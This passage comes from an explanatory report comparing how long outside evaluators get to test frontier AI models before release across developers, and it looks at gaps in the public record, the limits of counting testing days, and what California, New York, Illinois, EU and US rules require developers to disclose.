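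The two companies' figures also come from different sources. Seven of Anthropic's eight entries come from its own system cards, while seven of OpenAI's 11 come from evaluators' reports and disclosures. UK AISI and CAISI tested OpenAI models too, but nobody published how long they had to test them. If those windows were as short as the ones Anthropic disclosed, including them would lower OpenAI's median. Anthropic may look worse partly because it published more of its short windows.

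### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

The earlier table of top models lists 72 releases by six developers from 2024 to autumn 2026. Only 11 of them have a published figure for how long outside testing lasted.

| Developer | Top-model releases | With a testing time | What else is public about outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 | 7 | Named evaluators for many models |
| Anthropic | 16 | 4 | Named evaluators for many models |
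| Google | 15 | 0 | Unnamed groups had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks"; took part in METR's 2026 pilot |
| Meta | 7 | 0 | Took part in METR's 2026 pilot |
| xAI | 7 | 0 | Testing agreement with CAISI, May 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 10 | 0 | No entry in miclchen's list |

The zeros mean only that miclchen's list has no figure in days for these companies. The list ends in April 2026 and includes only models with a specific or approximate duration, so a model card from Meta, xAI or DeepSeek could contain a date that nobody has collected. The list also has no entries for Moonshot, Alibaba or any other Chinese developer.

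Google's practice is the best documented of the four. Kumari's November 2026 article, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes automated tests and manual red-teaming by specialist teams, with separate results in Gemini's documentation for content safety and advanced capabilities. These descriptions cover methods but not schedules. *Frontier AI Auditing* pointed out that Google DeepMind also tends not to name its outside testers. This affects both trust and the record of testing dates, because an unnamed evaluator is unlikely to publish its own account.

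The gap may narrow. Latent (2026), a personal newsletter, reports that CAISI announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Latent describes this as the first concrete case its writer had seen of pre-launch testing becoming a formal, repeated process. But CAISI's reports gave no dates despite its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the new agreements may not lead to published dates either.

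Developers' safety policies are a poor guide to how long their models get tested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Yet Anthropic's published testing windows are shorter than those of the only other company that can be compared. The scores measure written commitments, and a company with a detailed policy can still give testers a model only a week before launch.

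### Missing cards and missing dates

Some models came out without a system card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with none, saying that it was not a frontier model. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published the model's first card, a short one, about three weeks later. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o came 87 days after the launch.

It is unclear whether any developer did the same in 2026. Finding out would mean comparing publication dates with release dates for 21 top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alone, not counting smaller ones. A late card is more serious now because, since January 2026, California has required the developers its law covers to publish a report by the day of deployment.

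Models without a card probably had lighter testing than the flagships, because developers tend to skip the card when they consider a model less risky. Leaving these models out makes typical testing times look too long. It may also hide some shortening of testing times, since minor upgrades make up a larger share of releases now than in 2023.

The outside tests missing from the 2023 record distort the trend in the opposite direction. Nobody published ARC Evals' access dates, but if its access to GPT-4 had begun 30 days before release, the median lead for 2023 would drop from about 210 days to about 120. The decline since 2023 would still be large, but much of its size comes from having only one figure for that year, a very long one.

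Evaluators who are short of time have good reason to say so, as METR did with o3 and SecureBio with GPT-6 Astra, because readers need to know how far to trust the results. Evaluators with plenty of time have less reason to mention it, so the published testing windows are probably shorter than the unpublished ones from the same evaluators. If evaluators have become more willing to disclose since 2023, the decline would also look steeper than it was.

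Evaluators cannot always choose what to publish, however. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for a standard way to report AI tests, asks evaluators to state which legal or strategic constraints limited publication. It warns of a "file-drawer" risk, meaning that some results are never published. Those results might come disproportionately from testing windows that ended badly for the developer, and the public record does not show how long those windows were.

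Internal testing is the largest gap in the record. Kumari writes that much of the testing still happens inside the companies, but nearly all the dates for it come from OpenAI. OpenAI's figures can't show whether internal testing got longer or shorter, because they measure different things. They cover four days for a final check of GPT-4, one week for a set of tests on the launch model of GPT-4o, and at least 27 days for everything between a public warning about GPT-6 Astra and its release.

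### What a count of days leaves out

Suppose two evaluators test models for the same dangerous skill.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 15 weekdays | 5 weekdays |
| Testers | 2 | 5 |
| Person-days in total | 30 | 25 |
| Days spent preparing tests | 10 | 1 |
| Person-days left for testing | 10 | 20 |
| Attempts the developer allows per day | 100 | 500 |
| Attempts in total | 500 | 2,000 |

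Evaluator B has a third of Evaluator A's time and fewer person-days. But it reuses tests from an earlier model, so it spends twice as many person-days on testing and makes four times as many attempts. If each evaluator spreads its attempts evenly over 50 tasks, A makes ten per task and B makes 40. If the model fails every attempt at a task, its true success rate on that task could be up to 26% after A's ten attempts but about 7% after B's 40, at 95% confidence.

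The example assumes that B's old tests still work. A's longer window would be better for a new type of model that existing tests do not suit, such as o1 in 2024.

Automation lets developers run more tests in a day. Mint's December 2024 article *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes Newton Cheng of Anthropic starting a thousand copies of a model with one click, each told to hack into a simulated target. Within minutes, one copy reported success. His team ran thousands of tests in October 2024.

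More test runs don't produce proportionally more knowledge, because somebody has to judge the results. Companies increasingly use other AI models as judges. According to Kumari, Anthropic warned in November 2026 that such judges can miss harmful information and favour longer answers. They may rate a harmful response as safe because it contains a warning. Checking these judges takes expert time, which doesn't increase with computing power.

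Testing has also become harder. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that tests become less accurate as they move from a single model to systems of several agents, because each step adds sources of variation. Apollo Research (2026) makes a similar point about agents, which can choose their own strategy and don't behave the same way each time. An evaluator needs more runs, and longer ones, to learn the same amount. By this reasoning, evaluators can test less thoroughly than before, even though the median testing time has stayed at five weekdays.

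The depth of access also varies between entries in the table. METR could read GPT-5's chain of thought, but *Frontier AI Auditing* found that evaluators rarely, if ever, see a model's chain of thought or internals. OpenAI divides its outside testing into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts. Someone reviewing methods may need documents more than access to the model, so the number of days of access is a poor measure of that work.

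The number of days also doesn't show which version of the model the evaluator had. For at least three of the 14 releases in the table, it was an earlier checkpoint. As a partial remedy, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators lasting access to the same model after newer versions replace it. Evaluators could then repeat a test after release and measure how much the result had changed.

### What the disclosure rules require

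None of the three US state laws on frontier models lists test dates or durations among the things that developers must publish.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the report must give the model's release date, supported languages and outputs, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Developers can include all of this in a system card.

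A broad reading of "extent" might include the number of days, but a company could probably comply by naming the evaluators and describing what they tested. The law also lets developers redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, though a testing date is hard to present as a trade secret.

The law affects testing times indirectly in two ways. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that publishes a testing time has a legal reason to get it right. It also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. A developer that wrote a minimum testing time into its framework would therefore have to meet it, although Stelling and colleagues say it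 is unclear what would count as a violation.

New York's requirements are the same as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' transparency reports identical. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill as introduced, says that not all developers provide "consistent and sufficient" information. It calls for standardised disclosures, but its list of what they must contain does not include testing dates. The bill's section on rulemaking authority might allow the state to add them later.

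Under the bill, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving SecureBio access to evaluate a model does not trigger a report, but a limited launch to a few customers does. The bill would therefore date the release of a model like GPT-6 Astra to the day the first customers got it, and the tables here use the same rule.

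Illinois goes furthest. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the final text has the same list of contents as California's law but requires the summaries in a machine-readable format. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, which could include testing schedules, and the developer must publish a redacted audit report. That report does not have to include how long anyone tested a model.

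An appendix to the EU's Code of Practice recommends how much time developers should give evaluators, but it doesn't ask them to publish how much they gave. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that disclosures under the AI Act go to regulators, while California's go to the public. The AI Office could therefore have the testing dates that outsiders lack, and it would need them to judge whether an evaluator had the recommended 20 business days.

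In May 2026 the US federal government announced that it would test frontier models for national security risks before release (*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*). According to R&D World, the government has issued an order asking developers for access "up to 30 days" before they release a model to other trusted partners, down from 90. Thirty days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a developer that gave the full period would match the EU's figure. But the 30 days are a maximum, while the Code sets a minimum. The US framework is also voluntary, and its period ends when the model is released to partners, not to the public.

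SB 53 is meant to give policymakers evidence about AI risks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law. Developers could easily provide testing dates as evidence, since they already have them and the dates reveal little about how a model works. *Evaluation Cards* shows how developers could report them. It asks for a timeline from running the tests to releasing the results, who received the results at each stage, and whether the tested version differs from the released one.
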